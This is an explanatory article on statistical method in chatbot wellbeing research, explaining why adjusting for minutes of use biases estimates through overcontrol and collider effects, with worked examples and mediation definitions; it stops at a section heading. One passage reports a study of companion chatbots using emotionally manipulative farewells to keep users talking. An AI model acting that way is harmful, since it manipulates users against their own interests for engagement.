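# Controlling for engagement when measuring how chatbots affect user wellbeing

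## What chatbot wellbeing studies estimate, and where the amount of use comes in

Researchers who study how chatbots affect wellbeing usually measure how each person feels, with a questionnaire, and how much they use the chatbot, in minutes, messages, sessions or active days. Many then compare people while "controlling for" use, meaning that they include it in a statistical model alongside whatever they want to study. Depending on what the researcher wants to estimate, this can remove bias, or it can create bias because the chatbot itself changes how much people use it.

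Suppose a company has a plain version of its chatbot and a warmer one, and a researcher randomly assigns each volunteer to one of them. For a month, people use their version as much as they like. Those with the plain version average 7.5 minutes a day, and those with the warmer one average 10. Everyone then fills in a loneliness questionnaire scored from 1 to 4, and an analyst compares the two groups' loneliness, controlling for minutes per day. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) adjusted for daily minutes in a similar way in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, their analysis of a ChatGPT trial run by OpenAI and MIT.

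### Potential outcomes and the estimand

The treatment is the version of the chatbot, and the outcome is the loneliness score. Each volunteer has two potential outcomes, the score $Y(0)$ after a month with the plain version and the score $Y(1)$ after a month with the warmer one. The effect on that volunteer is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. Nobody can observe this effect, because each volunteer can use only one version during that month. The textbook chapter *Causal inference using regression on the treatment variable* introduces this as the fundamental problem of causal inference.

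Suppose, though, that the volunteers come in four equally common types, and that someone could see both months for each.

| Type | Minutes, plain | Minutes, warm | Loneliness, plain | Loneliness, warm | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 10 | 1.8 | 2.0 | +0.2 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Cara | 10 | 15 | 2.6 | 2.8 | +0.2 |
| Dan | 10 | 10 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Average | 7.5 | 10 | 2.1 | 2.2 | +0.1 |

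The average effect, $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$, is +0.1. This is a total effect, which includes every way the warmer version changes loneliness, through extra minutes or otherwise. In this example, the whole effect comes from extra minutes. Ana and Cara stay five minutes longer with the warmer version and end up lonelier, while Ben's and Dan's minutes and loneliness don't change.

An estimand is the exact quantity a study aims to estimate. *What Is Your Estimand?* asks researchers to state it "in precise terms that exist outside of any statistical model". "The change in average loneliness after a month if all these volunteers got the warmer version instead of the plain one" meets that standard, but "the coefficient on version, controlling for minutes" doesn't, because it names a procedure without stating the quantity to be estimated.

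Real data contain only one month per person, but the coin flip makes up for this. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes randomisation as producing exchangeable groups, meaning that if the researcher had swapped the two groups' versions, the expected results for each version would have been the same. The warm group's average therefore estimates what everyone would have scored on average with the warmer version, and the difference between the groups' averages estimates the +0.1. Randomisation makes the groups comparable on average, though they can still differ by chance in a small trial. This guarantee applies only to the groups created by the coin flip, not to groups that form later, such as everyone who ended up at ten minutes a day.

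### What it means to hold minutes fixed

A regression that "holds minutes fixed" compares different people who happened to have similar minutes, and relies on a fitted line where the data are thin. The phrase doesn't mean that anyone set all users' minutes to the same number. *Regressions are commonly misinterpreted* (2016) makes the general point that the held-constant reading "does not accurately reflect how multiple regression works".

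The four types show what can go wrong. At ten minutes a day, the plain group contains Cara and Dan, whose loneliness averages 2.5. The warm group at ten minutes contains Ana and Dan, who average 2.2. So the warmer version looks 0.3 points better, mostly because Ana was less lonely than Cara to begin with. A linear regression pools comparisons of this kind. Within the two groups, loneliness rises by about 0.133 points per extra minute, the groups differ by 2.5 minutes, and the adjusted difference is

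$$0.1 - 0.133 \times 2.5 \approx -0.23.$$

The adjusted estimate of −0.23 makes the warmer version look beneficial, even though it makes half of the people lonelier and no one less lonely. If everyone talked for the same time, the version's effect in this example would be zero. The regression overcorrects because its slope of 0.133 combines the effect of a minute of talking on a person (0.04 points, from Ana and Cara) with the tendency of lonelier types to talk longer on either version. These numbers were chosen to make the distortion obvious, and in a real trial it could be small or go the other way.

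### Confounder, mediator, collider

Causal diagrams make it easier to see when this will happen. Each arrow stands for an assumed causal effect, and Rohrer (2018), in *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation*, shows that even long chains of arrows break down into three elementary patterns. Use can occupy the middle of any of them:

```
Confounder:  version <-- use --> wellbeing
Mediator:    version --> use --> wellbeing
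Collider:    version --> use <-- earlier loneliness --> wellbeing
```

The top diagram shows a study without random assignment. If the company offers the warmer version to its heaviest users first, and heavy use affects wellbeing whichever version people have, the two groups differ before anyone has tried the new version. A raw comparison then mixes the effect of the version with the effect of earlier use. Earlier use is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome, and an analyst who doesn't adjust for it will misestimate the version's effect.

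The middle diagram reverses one arrow, so that the version changes use and use changes wellbeing. This makes use a mediator. Conditioning on a mediator blocks the path through it, so the estimate leaves out part of the total effect. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) calls this overcontrol bias when the total effect is the target.

A collider is a variable with two or more causes. Use is a collider here because both the chatbot's version and earlier loneliness affect it. The coin flip makes version and earlier loneliness unrelated among all volunteers, but they are related among people who talk for ten minutes a day. Someone who talks that long to the plain version is probably like Cara or Dan, who was fairly lonely already, while someone with the warmer version may be like Ana, who kept talking because of the warmth. Holding use fixed therefore creates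 a difference in earlier loneliness between the groups, which the coin flip had removed.

In a trial where people choose how long they use the chatbot, the amount of use is typically both a mediator and a collider. Cinelli and colleagues show this combination in a diagram where an unmeasured cause affects both the mediator and the outcome. In their diagram, the unadjusted comparison still gives the total effect. Adjusting for the mediator no longer gives the total effect, and it also gives a biased estimate of the controlled direct effect, which is the effect the treatment would have if everyone's use were fixed at the same level.

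In a randomised trial, an analyst can usually adjust safely for minutes of chatbot use in the month before randomisation, because the treatment cannot have affected them. Minutes from the month after are a post-treatment variable, one that the treatment may have affected. Use and wellbeing may also affect each other over time. A lonely Monday may lead to a long chat on Tuesday, which may alter how lonely the person is on Wednesday. Rohrer handles such feedback loops by giving each measurement its own place in the causal diagram, and chatbot use should be handled the same way. A column labelled "average daily minutes" instead combines use on different days into one number. Such a column can easily become a bad control, the usual name for a variable whose inclusion moves an estimate away from the estimand. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* warns that a badly chosen control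 can leave more bias than no control at all.

### Access, design and amount

"The effect of chatbots on loneliness" can refer to three treatments: having a chatbot or not, having one design or another, and using the same chatbot more or less. Headlines rarely separate these, and the amount of use has a different role in each.

*Access.* In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group talked to a companion chatbot and the other played word games, each for at least ten minutes on most days over three weeks. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, though the chatbot group reported more desire to connect with others (1.95 against 1.46 after a week). Minutes with the chatbot are almost the treatment itself, because nearly all of a chatbot's effect on its user comes through use. The word-game group had no chatbot minutes by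 design, so an analyst could not compare the two groups at the same amount of use.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave 2,028 British adults one of five variants of a single language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They also randomised whether the model could draw on earlier chats. Participants had one conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, which left warmth little room to lengthen use. The study therefore comes close to comparing the variants at equal use without regression adjustment. It found no discernible difference between warm and cold variants in emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). In an ordinary product, users choose how much to chat, so the amount of use becomes a mediator between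 warmth and wellbeing.

The amount of use can itself be the treatment. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. More intensive use at follow-up was associated with less time spent with other people in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and less time in person was associated with lower wellbeing. Because heavy use was not randomly assigned, such a study needs to control for the causes of use, such as earlier loneliness or a week with few plans. The study did account for earlier wellbeing. But it measured use, time with people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so less time with people may have led to heavier use, as it might well for someone who turned to the app after their friends moved away.

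The amount of use is also the least well-defined of the three treatments. *Causal Inference* cautions that an effect is not well defined when a treatment comes in several versions with different results. Ten extra minutes of use may affect a user differently if they stayed because they had a free evening than if they stayed because the chatbot begged them to.

### Compared with what?

A causal question has to specify both a treatment and an alternative. *Causal Inference* gives the example of aspirin, whose effect has no clear meaning until someone specifies how much is taken, for how long, and compared with what. For chatbots, the choice of alternative can change whether the effect is positive or negative. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking with GPT-3, talking with an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube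 or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by roughly the same amount after talking with the chatbot or the stranger, and did not fall after YouTube or solitary thought. The chatbot therefore relieved loneliness compared with YouTube or solitary thought, but did about as much as a stranger did. The experiment did not include time with friends or family, which is perhaps the comparison that worries people most.

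Tappin argues that to learn what chatbots do to society, researchers should compare chatbot use with whatever people would otherwise have been doing. A developer choosing between two releases needs to compare them with each other. A result from one comparison does not carry over to the other, because a warm chatbot could be worse than a plain one and still better than an evening alone.

Controlling for use also changes the comparison. In the two-version case, people with the plain chatbot have 2.5 more minutes a day for something else. Any effect of that time on their wellbeing is part of the total effect, but a comparison at equal minutes leaves it out.

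### How a chatbot changes use, and how researchers measure wellbeing

This matters because a chatbot's design can influence use a good deal. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had 1,161 American adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The bot's reply was chosen at random, and people could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. They stayed 16 seconds on average after a neutral farewell, 55 seconds after the bot complained that it had not had an answer, and 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Curiosity and anger helped to explain the extra engagement; enjoyment did not. The experiment measured only the seconds after a single scripted goodbye, so it shows that one sentence can change how long people stay, but not how much a month's use would grow. De Freitas and colleagues also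 found manipulative replies to 37% of farewells across five popular companion apps.

Voice also seems to increase use. Fang and colleagues recorded 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with an expressive voice. The evidence on warmth is less direct, because Kirk and colleagues set the schedule of use and could only ask people how appealing they found the model. On a 100-point scale, people rated warm variants 11 points more engaging than cold ones at the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Even so, warmth raised their stated intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points. Memory of earlier chats made no difference to how engaging or likeable people found the model, which is a reason not to assume that every feature meant to keep people using a chatbot works.

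Studies almost always measure wellbeing with questionnaires. Kirk and colleagues used short standard scales for loneliness, depression and anxiety, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month, and also asked about mood around each conversation. Warm variants improved mood in the moment by 2.5 points out of 100 but left the monthly measures unchanged. Some scales also overlap with the amount of use. One preregistered outcome in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper on the OpenAI and MIT trial, is problematic use of the chatbot, which includes excessive use. Adjusting that outcome for minutes of use therefore partly controls for the outcome itself.

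Researchers who accept all of these definitions can still disagree about what to do with a column of minutes, and they tend to take one of three positions:

- Leave use out of the regression, because the chatbot changed it and its consequences belong to the chatbot's effect.
- Hold use fixed, because the question is whether one chatbot is better or worse for people than another when they spend the same amount of time with it.
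- Adjust for use as a confounder, because people who were already heavy users differ from light users in ways that affect both which chatbot they have and how they feel.

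## The case for leaving use out of the regression

When a company replaces its plain chatbot with a warmer one, users get warmer replies and, unless the company caps their minutes, any longer conversations that result. Anyone deciding whether to release the warmer version, or asking afterwards whether it made people lonelier, therefore wants to know the total effect. If the extra minutes make people lonelier, the warmer version caused that loneliness too, and controlling for minutes removes it from the estimate.

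In a randomised trial, the difference in average loneliness between the groups estimates the chatbot's effect without any data on minutes of use, as long as the trial has outcomes for everyone (losing people who quit partway can bias the comparison). Adding minutes to the regression makes that estimate worse.

### How the warning developed

Ronald Fisher pioneered the randomised experiment, but in *Causal inference using potential outcomes*, Rubin (2005) judged that he gave "generally flawed advice" about using analysis of covariance, a form of regression adjustment, on variables that come after treatment. Rubin's explanation was that Fisher never used potential outcomes, which make the problem easier to see. Each volunteer has two possible amounts of use, $M(0)$ with the plain version and $M(1)$ with the warmer one, just as each has two possible loneliness scores. The recorded minutes are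 $M(0)$ for one group and $M(1)$ for the other, so two people in different groups who both used the chatbot for ten minutes may have little in common.

In *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, Rosenbaum (1984) concluded that no single policy on adjusting for post-treatment variables is always right in observational studies, where treatment isn't assigned at random. Adjusting may be advisable if the variable can stand in for an important earlier variable that nobody measured, or if the groups differ a lot on a variable that the treatment shouldn't have changed much. In both cases, he wanted researchers to check how their conclusions would shift under different assumptions about the treatment's effect on that variable. Neither case gives much reason to adjust for use in a randomised chatbot trial, because randomisation already balances earlier variables on average, measured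 or not, and a change in the chatbot's design would be expected to change use.

The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke offered a simpler test in a 2009 textbook. Cinelli and colleagues quote their definition of bad controls as "variables that are themselves outcome variables in the notional experiment at hand". The standard example is a study of how a college degree affects earnings. Occupation predicts earnings well, but it is a bad control because a degree helps people into better-paid occupations. Minutes of chatbot use are also a bad control by this test. Fang and colleagues treated use as an outcome when they compared daily minutes between text and voice.

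Rules based on timing are a little crude, though. In a guide first posted in 2019, Cinelli and colleagues used causal diagrams to show that some post-treatment variables are harmless as controls and some pre-treatment variables are harmful. One harmful pre-treatment variable shares an unmeasured cause with the treatment. Another affects the treatment itself, and controlling for it amplifies any existing confounding. Neither problem can arise when treatment is assigned at random, so limiting the controls to variables measured before assignment is still safe in a randomised trial.

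### Two faults in one coefficient

Controlling for use goes wrong in two ways at once, and a small linear model separates them. Let $T$ be 1 for the warmer version and 0 for the plain one, $M$ the minutes of use per day, and $Y$ loneliness at the end of the trial. Let $U$ be earlier loneliness, which the analyst hasn't measured. Leaving out constants,

$$M = aT + lU + e$$

$$Y = dT + bM + kU + \text{noise}.$$

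The warmer version adds $a$ minutes a day, and each extra minute changes final loneliness by $b$. Any effect of the version on final loneliness that doesn't run through minutes is $d$. Earlier loneliness changes use by $l$ and final loneliness by $k$. Everything else that affects use, such as free evenings, is in $e$. $U$ is scaled to have variance 1, and $e$ has variance $s^2$. A coin flip decides $T$, so $T$ is unrelated to $U$, $e$ and the noise.

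Substituting the equation for $M$ into the one for $Y$ gives the total effect:

$$Y = (d + ab)T + (k + bl)U + be + \text{noise}.$$

The last three terms average the same in both groups, so the plain difference in averages estimates $d + ab$.

Now add $M$ to the regression. The analyst can't observe $U$, but $T$ and $M$ together carry information about it. The quantity $M - aT = lU + e$ is how much longer someone talks than is typical for their version, and people who talk unusually long tend to be lonelier when $l$ is positive. The best linear guess at $U$ is

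$$\frac{l}{l^2+s^2}\,(M - aT).$$

Putting this guess in place of $U$ in the equation for $Y$ gives

$$Y = \left(d - \frac{akl}{l^2+s^2}\right)T + \left(b + \frac{kl}{l^2+s^2}\right)M + \text{remainder},$$

where the remainder is uncorrelated with $T$ and $M$. The two brackets are therefore the coefficients that a large sample would give. Subtracting the total effect from the coefficient on $T$ leaves the bias:

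$$\text{bias} = -ab - \frac{akl}{l^2+s^2}.$$

The $-ab$ part is overcontrol. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) defines this error to include controlling for a proxy downstream of the mediator. An analyst who controls for message count instead of minutes still makes this error, because the count reflects how long people talk, so controlling for it removes part of the effect.

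The rest of the bias arises because use is also a collider, and it can occur even if minutes of use have no effect on loneliness. Cinelli and colleagues derive the same term for variables scaled to a variance of one, and *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) proves a more general version of the split for linear models. Sociologists face both problems too. *When less conditioning provides better estimates* warns against controlling for a father's education when estimating how a mother's education affects their child's, because doing so can make the mother's education correlate with unmeasured traits of the father that also affect the child.

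### A worked example

Suppose the warmer version adds 2 minutes a day ($a = 2$), and each minute raises loneliness by 0.05 points ($b = 0.05$) on the 1-to-4 scale. The version has no other effect ($d = 0$). Earlier loneliness and everything else contribute equally to differences in use ($l = 1$, $s^2 = 1$), and $k = 0.2$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = 0 + 2 \times 0.05 = +0.10,$$

$$\text{estimate controlling for use} = 0 - \frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 1}{1 + 1} = -0.20.$$

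The warmer version makes people lonelier, but the estimate adjusted for use suggests that it makes them less lonely. Overcontrol accounts for 0.10 points of the 0.30-point gap between the true effect and the adjusted estimate, and collider bias accounts for the other 0.20.

To see where the 0.20 comes from, suppose people average 8 minutes with the plain version and 10 with the warmer one, and two people, one using each version, both talk for 9. The person with the plain version talks a minute longer than is usual for it. On average, half of that extra minute reflects earlier loneliness, so this person probably started out half a standard deviation lonelier than average. The person with the warmer version talks a minute less than usual, so they probably started out half a standard deviation less lonely than average. At equal minutes, then, users of the warmer version were one standard deviation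 less lonely to begin with than users of the plain one. Multiplying by $k = 0.2$ gives the 0.20 points that the regression attributes to the warmer version.

The birth-weight paradox, which Cinelli and colleagues discuss, is an example of this pattern from epidemiology. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight, those of smokers die less often. A plausible explanation is that a non-smoker's low-weight baby must be small for some other reason, such as a birth defect or malnutrition, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

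A good baseline questionnaire fixes only part of this. If the analyst measured earlier loneliness perfectly and added it to the regression along with use, the collider term would vanish, but the coefficient on the version would be $d$, which is zero here, while the true total effect would still be +0.10. Earlier loneliness is also probably not the only thing that affects both use and later wellbeing. A breakup in the second week of the trial could affect both, and no baseline questionnaire would record it. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) allows for such unmeasured common causes even in a randomised experiment, because researchers randomise only the treatment.

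None of this depends on straight lines. *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) proves that in a randomised trial, comparing the two groups at the same value $m$ of a post-treatment variable gives

$$E[Y(1) \mid M(1) = m] - E[Y(0) \mid M(0) = m].$$

The left-hand average is for people who would talk for $m$ minutes with the warmer version, and the right-hand one is for people who would talk for $m$ minutes with the plain version. Adding and subtracting $E[Y(0) \mid M(1) = m]$ splits the difference into a real effect and a difference between people:

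$$E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid M(1) = m] \;+\; \Big\{E[Y(0) \mid M(1) = m] - E[Y(0) \mid M(0) = m]\Big\}.$$

The part in curly brackets compares how lonely two groups of people would be with the *same* plain version, so it contains no effect of the warmer one. The same problem arises when researchers control for variables they extract from conversations after treatment begins, such as a language model's rating of each transcript's emotional tone.

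### The least-squares identity

Readers of a published study rarely know $k$ or $l$, but they can often work out how far the control moved the estimate. Fit a regression of loneliness on version and use, and then average the fitted equation within each group. Least squares forces the residuals to average zero in each group, so subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

$$\text{unadjusted coefficient} = \text{adjusted coefficient} + (\text{slope on use}) \times (\text{difference in average use}).$$

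In the example, the slope on use is $0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15$, so the identity is $0.10 = -0.20 + 0.15 \times 2$. The calculation for Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan used the same identity. It holds exactly in any dataset, as long as both regressions use the same people and the same other controls. If there are other controls, the difference in average use has to be adjusted for them too. The size of the shift therefore depends only on the slope on use and the difference in use. But the identity is only arithmetic, so we can't use it to decide which coefficient answers the question.

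The identity also implies that if heavier users are lonelier, for whatever reason, controlling for use always shifts the estimate in favour of the version that people use more. Suppose the company in the example makes its chatbot more compelling, so that it adds 4 minutes a day instead of 2. The true harm doubles from +0.10 to +0.20, but the adjusted estimate goes from −0.20 to −0.40, so the chatbot appears to do people twice as much good. A company that used the adjusted estimate to choose between designs would reward whatever kept people talking, including the kind of manipulative farewell that De Freitas and colleagues tested.

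### How often researchers do this, and how much it matters

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, reviewed the 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them (46.7%), the researchers conditioned on a variable that the treatment could have affected. In 24 articles, they controlled for such a variable or interacted it with the treatment, and in some of these they also dropped participants based on one. In nine articles, the researchers conditioned on a variable even though their own analysis had shown that the treatment changed it.

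The 35 published conclusions aren't necessarily wrong. The count includes articles with post-treatment dropout, which researchers can't always prevent, and Montgomery and colleagues mention a few cases where the problem affected so few participants that the results would hardly change. Still, experimenters have less excuse for this mistake than most researchers, since they know exactly when the treatment began.

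Montgomery and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,234 people recruited online to see how large the distortion can get. Everyone read a short biography of Allison Eid, a Colorado Supreme Court justice. The treatment group's version added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible US Supreme Court nominee. Participants, most of them Democrats, then rated on a four-point scale how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office. The mention of Trump lowered support by 0.214 points.

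A reviewer might wonder whether the endorsement worked by making Eid seem more conservative, and ask to control for the distance between each participant's politics and hers. But participants placed Eid on the political scale after reading the biography, so the endorsement could change that distance. Adding the control shrank the estimate to −0.057, no longer distinguishable from zero. Splitting the sample by that distance distorted the results even more. The endorsement appeared to *raise* support by 0.257 among people who placed themselves within a point of Eid and to lower it by 0.460 among everyone else. Studies of heavy chatbot users split their samples in much the same way, and *Post-treatment problems* (2025) repeats the warning for any subgroup that researchers define after treatment.

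Participants reported their own politics before they read anything, so the coin flip should have balanced politics between the groups. Among those who felt close to Eid, however, the treatment group averaged 4.63 on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, and the control group averaged 3.65. The endorsement had made Eid look about a point more conservative, so the people who felt close to her in the treatment group were more conservative too. This is the collider fault. The change from −0.214 to −0.057 is harder to interpret, because it mixes that fault with overcontrol. The identity does explain the size of the change. With a slope of −0.207 on distance, the endorsement must have increased the average distance by about 0.76 points.

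Montgomery and colleagues also reanalyzed a field experiment by David Broockman and Daniel Butler, in which legislators sent letters to their constituents. A letter defending a position that the recipient disagreed with raised approval of the legislator by 13.5 percentage points. Montgomery and colleagues then deliberately made a mistake that Broockman and Butler had avoided, by controlling for whether people remembered getting a letter. The estimate fell to 7.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The sample was small (193 people before the control and 183 after), and they acknowledge that the difference between the two estimates may not itself be significant. But they point out that a researcher who ran only the second regression would have reported no detectable effect.

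Controlling for something the treatment may have affected sometimes does little harm. Dickson, Gordon and Huber ran a laboratory game over several rounds, and their published analysis controlled for players' behaviour in earlier rounds. That behaviour was not a true baseline, because players were already under the rules the experimenters had assigned them. Last week's minutes of use in a month-long chatbot trial are likewise recorded after treatment has begun. When Montgomery and colleagues reanalysed the game, adding these controls barely changed the main estimate (−1.055 without them, −1.053 with them) but halved another, from −0.368 to −0.183, and nobody could have known in advance which estimate would change. Neither of the latter two figures was distinguishable from zero.

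### Four reasons people give for controlling anyway

**"It adds precision."** Controls can reduce noise, and Montgomery and colleagues recommend using them for that purpose, as long as researchers measure them before treatment. Use during the trial is a poor choice even on these terms. It does explain some of the variation in loneliness, but it also overlaps with the version, which leaves less independent variation in the version to learn from. Take the worked example with 1,000 volunteers, half in each group, and random noise in loneliness with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the version's coefficient is then about:

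| Control | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.10 | 0.035 |
| Use during the trial | −0.20 | 0.040 |
| Loneliness before the trial | +0.10 | 0.032 |

Controlling for use makes this estimate both wrong and noisier. If the outcome were less noisy, controlling for use could make the estimate more precise, but it would still measure the wrong quantity. In the real examples, the standard error fell slightly in the judge experiment (from 0.044 to 0.041) and rose in the letter experiment (from 0.058 to 0.064), where the sample also shrank a little. Earlier loneliness is the better control here.

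In a randomized trial, a difference in use between the groups during the trial doesn't make the comparison unfair, because it reflects the treatment, plus some chance. The worry about fairness comes from observational research, where a difference between groups often means that different kinds of people chose different treatments. If people given a warmer chatbot talk for two more minutes a day because of its warmth, that extra time is one of the trial's findings. An analyst can safely adjust for a chance difference in use *before* the trial.

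Finding no significant difference in use between the groups is only partly reassuring. The identity implies that if average use is exactly equal in the two groups, adding it to a simple linear regression doesn't change the version's coefficient. A non-significant difference is weaker evidence, because a small trial can easily miss a difference that matters. With a slope of 0.15, a difference of only 40 seconds a day moves the estimate by 0.10 points, which is as large as the true effect in the example. Equal averages can also hide opposite changes. A version that made lonely people talk more and everyone else talk less could leave the average unchanged, but the heaviest users of the two versions would still be different kinds of people. Montgomery and colleagues similarly argue that to be sure a variable is unaffected, a researcher would have to assume that the treatment changed it for nobody.

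Controlling for use can push an estimate away from zero, so it doesn't always make the result more conservative. In the worked example, it turns a harm of 0.10 into a benefit of 0.20. With a few changes to the example, it produces an effect where there is none.

### When the bias is zero

The bias equals $-a$ times the slope on use, so it is zero if the version doesn't change average use or if the slope is zero. In each row below, only the listed assumptions change.

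| Change to the example | True total effect | Estimate controlling for use |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Other causes of use vary much more ($s^2 = 9$) | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Earlier loneliness doesn't affect use ($l = 0$) | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| Lonelier people use the chatbot less ($l = -1$) | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| The same, and earlier loneliness matters half as much ($l = -1$, $k = 0.1$) | +0.10 | +0.10 |
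| Minutes don't affect loneliness ($b = 0$) | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| The version doesn't change use ($a = 0$) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The row with $b = 0$ is perhaps the most worrying, because controlling for minutes looks harmless when minutes have no effect. Montgomery and colleagues work through the same case with a hypothetical civics class that increases students' interest in politics but has no effect on whether they vote. Controlling for interest still makes the class appear to reduce turnout, because students who stay uninterested despite the class tend to come from poorer families, who vote less anyway.

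In the row where the estimate comes out right with $l = -1$ and $k = 0.1$, the two faults happen to cancel, which an analyst has no reason to count on. The slope is more dependably zero when the control has no link to the outcome except through the treatment, a case that Cinelli and colleagues list among their harmless post-treatment variables. Each version's electricity consumption per reply would probably qualify. Minutes of use would qualify only if they neither affected wellbeing nor shared any causes with it, and a researcher who believed that would have little reason to control for them.

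## The case for comparing people at equal use

Controlling for use removes the part of a chatbot's effect that comes from longer or shorter conversations. The rest is the direct effect, which is what some people want to know. A designer choosing between two voices may want to know which is better for someone over the same ten minutes. A regulator planning a daily limit may want to know whether a warmer version of the chatbot would still make people lonelier once the limit was in force.

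Whether a control is bad depends on the estimand, so the warning against controlling for use doesn't apply here as it stands. Cinelli and colleagues themselves consider adjusting for use appropriate when the target is the controlled direct effect, provided nothing unmeasured affects both use and wellbeing. The researcher means to remove the part of the effect that runs through use, so overcontrol is no longer an error, though collider bias still is.

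*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives a good reason to measure direct effects. A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. The pill's total effect therefore depends on how likely the women in the study were to become pregnant, while its direct effect is biological and more stable across populations. The same may be true of chatbots. How much longer people talk to a warmer version probably depends on prices, notifications and message limits, which a company can change within a month. The effect of that warmth during ten minutes of conversation may change less.

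Researchers who want to estimate a direct effect should say so. Most who control for post-treatment variables don't seem to be trying to estimate one. Montgomery and colleagues found 24 political science articles with such a control, and only six of them used a mediation technique.

### Controlled, natural and indirect effects

*Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) began the formal study of these quantities, and Pearl later defined them without assuming a linear model. Let $Y(t, m)$ be a person's loneliness if they get version $t$ and someone sets their use to $m$ minutes a day. As before, $M(t)$ is the use they would choose with version $t$, so their ordinary potential outcome $Y(t)$ equals $Y(t, M(t))$.

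The controlled direct effect sets everyone's use to the same level:

$$\text{CDE}(m) = E[Y(1, m) - Y(0, m)].$$

The natural direct effect gives people the warmer version but keeps each person at the minutes they would have chosen with the plain one:

$$\text{NDE} = E[Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))].$$

The natural indirect effect, or just the indirect effect, leaves people with the plain version but has each of them talk for as long as they would have talked to the warmer one:

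$$\text{NIE} = E[Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))].$$

Pearl explains the difference with a drug that gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The total effect tells us how much good the drug does, given how patients currently take aspirin. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment needs the controlled direct effect, with aspirin and without it. The manufacturer, who wonders whether the drug would still work if chemists removed the headache, needs the natural direct effect, because patients would go on taking different amounts of aspirin for other reasons. The chatbot questions line up in the same way:

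| Effect | What happens to use | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Each person chooses | Should the company release the warmer version? |
| Controlled direct | Everyone gets $m$ minutes | Would the version matter if everyone had the same fixed daily session? |
| Natural direct | Each person keeps their plain-version minutes | Would the warmer version matter if the company removed whatever makes people stay longer? |
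| Indirect | Each person gets their warm-version minutes, with the plain version | What would happen if the plain version kept people talking for as long as the warmer one does? |

If every minute has the same effect whichever version people use, the controlled and natural direct effects are equal, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Otherwise there is a different controlled direct effect for each number of minutes. Suppose a minute a day adds 0.05 points of loneliness with the plain version and 0.07 with the warmer one, but the warmer version also lowers loneliness by 0.16 points regardless of how long people talk. Then

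$$\text{CDE}(m) = -0.16 + 0.02m.$$

The warmer version is 0.06 points better at 5 minutes a day, no different at 8, and 0.14 points worse at 15. Someone who reports "the effect at equal use" without stating the amount of use could be reporting any of these.

In the same example, suppose people average 8 minutes with the plain version and 10 with the warmer one. The natural direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is $2 \times 0.05 = 0.10$, but the total effect is 0.14. The other 0.04 arises because people spend the two extra minutes with the warmer version, where each minute does 0.02 points more harm. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, make the two effects add up to the total by pairing the direct effect under one version with the indirect effect under the other. Here, the indirect effect with the warmer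 version is $2 \times 0.07 = 0.14$.

Vansteelandt's *Mediation analysis* gives a starker example of how the direct effect can depend on the level chosen for the mediator. In a trial of a microbicide against HIV, condom use is a mediator. The microbicide's direct effect would probably be zero if everyone always used condoms, so a researcher who wants to know what it does for people without condoms has to set condom use to zero. Vansteelandt adds that forcing one level on everybody isn't realistic in that setting, which is a reason to look at natural effects.

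### The worked example with earlier loneliness measured

In the linear example used against controlling for use, the warmer version adds 2 minutes a day ($a = 2$) and makes people lonelier only through those minutes, by 0.05 points each. If the researchers measured earlier loneliness, $U$, and nothing else affects both minutes and final loneliness, a regression on version, minutes and $U$ separates the effects:

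$$\text{direct effect} = 0, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = 2 \times 0.05 = 0.10, \qquad \text{total effect} = 0.10.$$

The direct effect of 0 is the right number for a regulator who could give everyone the same minutes, since the version would then make no difference, but not for someone deciding whether to release the warmer version. The −0.20 from the regression without $U$ is wrong for both, so a researcher can't justify a regression on version and minutes just by announcing afterwards that the direct effect was the target.

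### What randomising the chatbot doesn't supply

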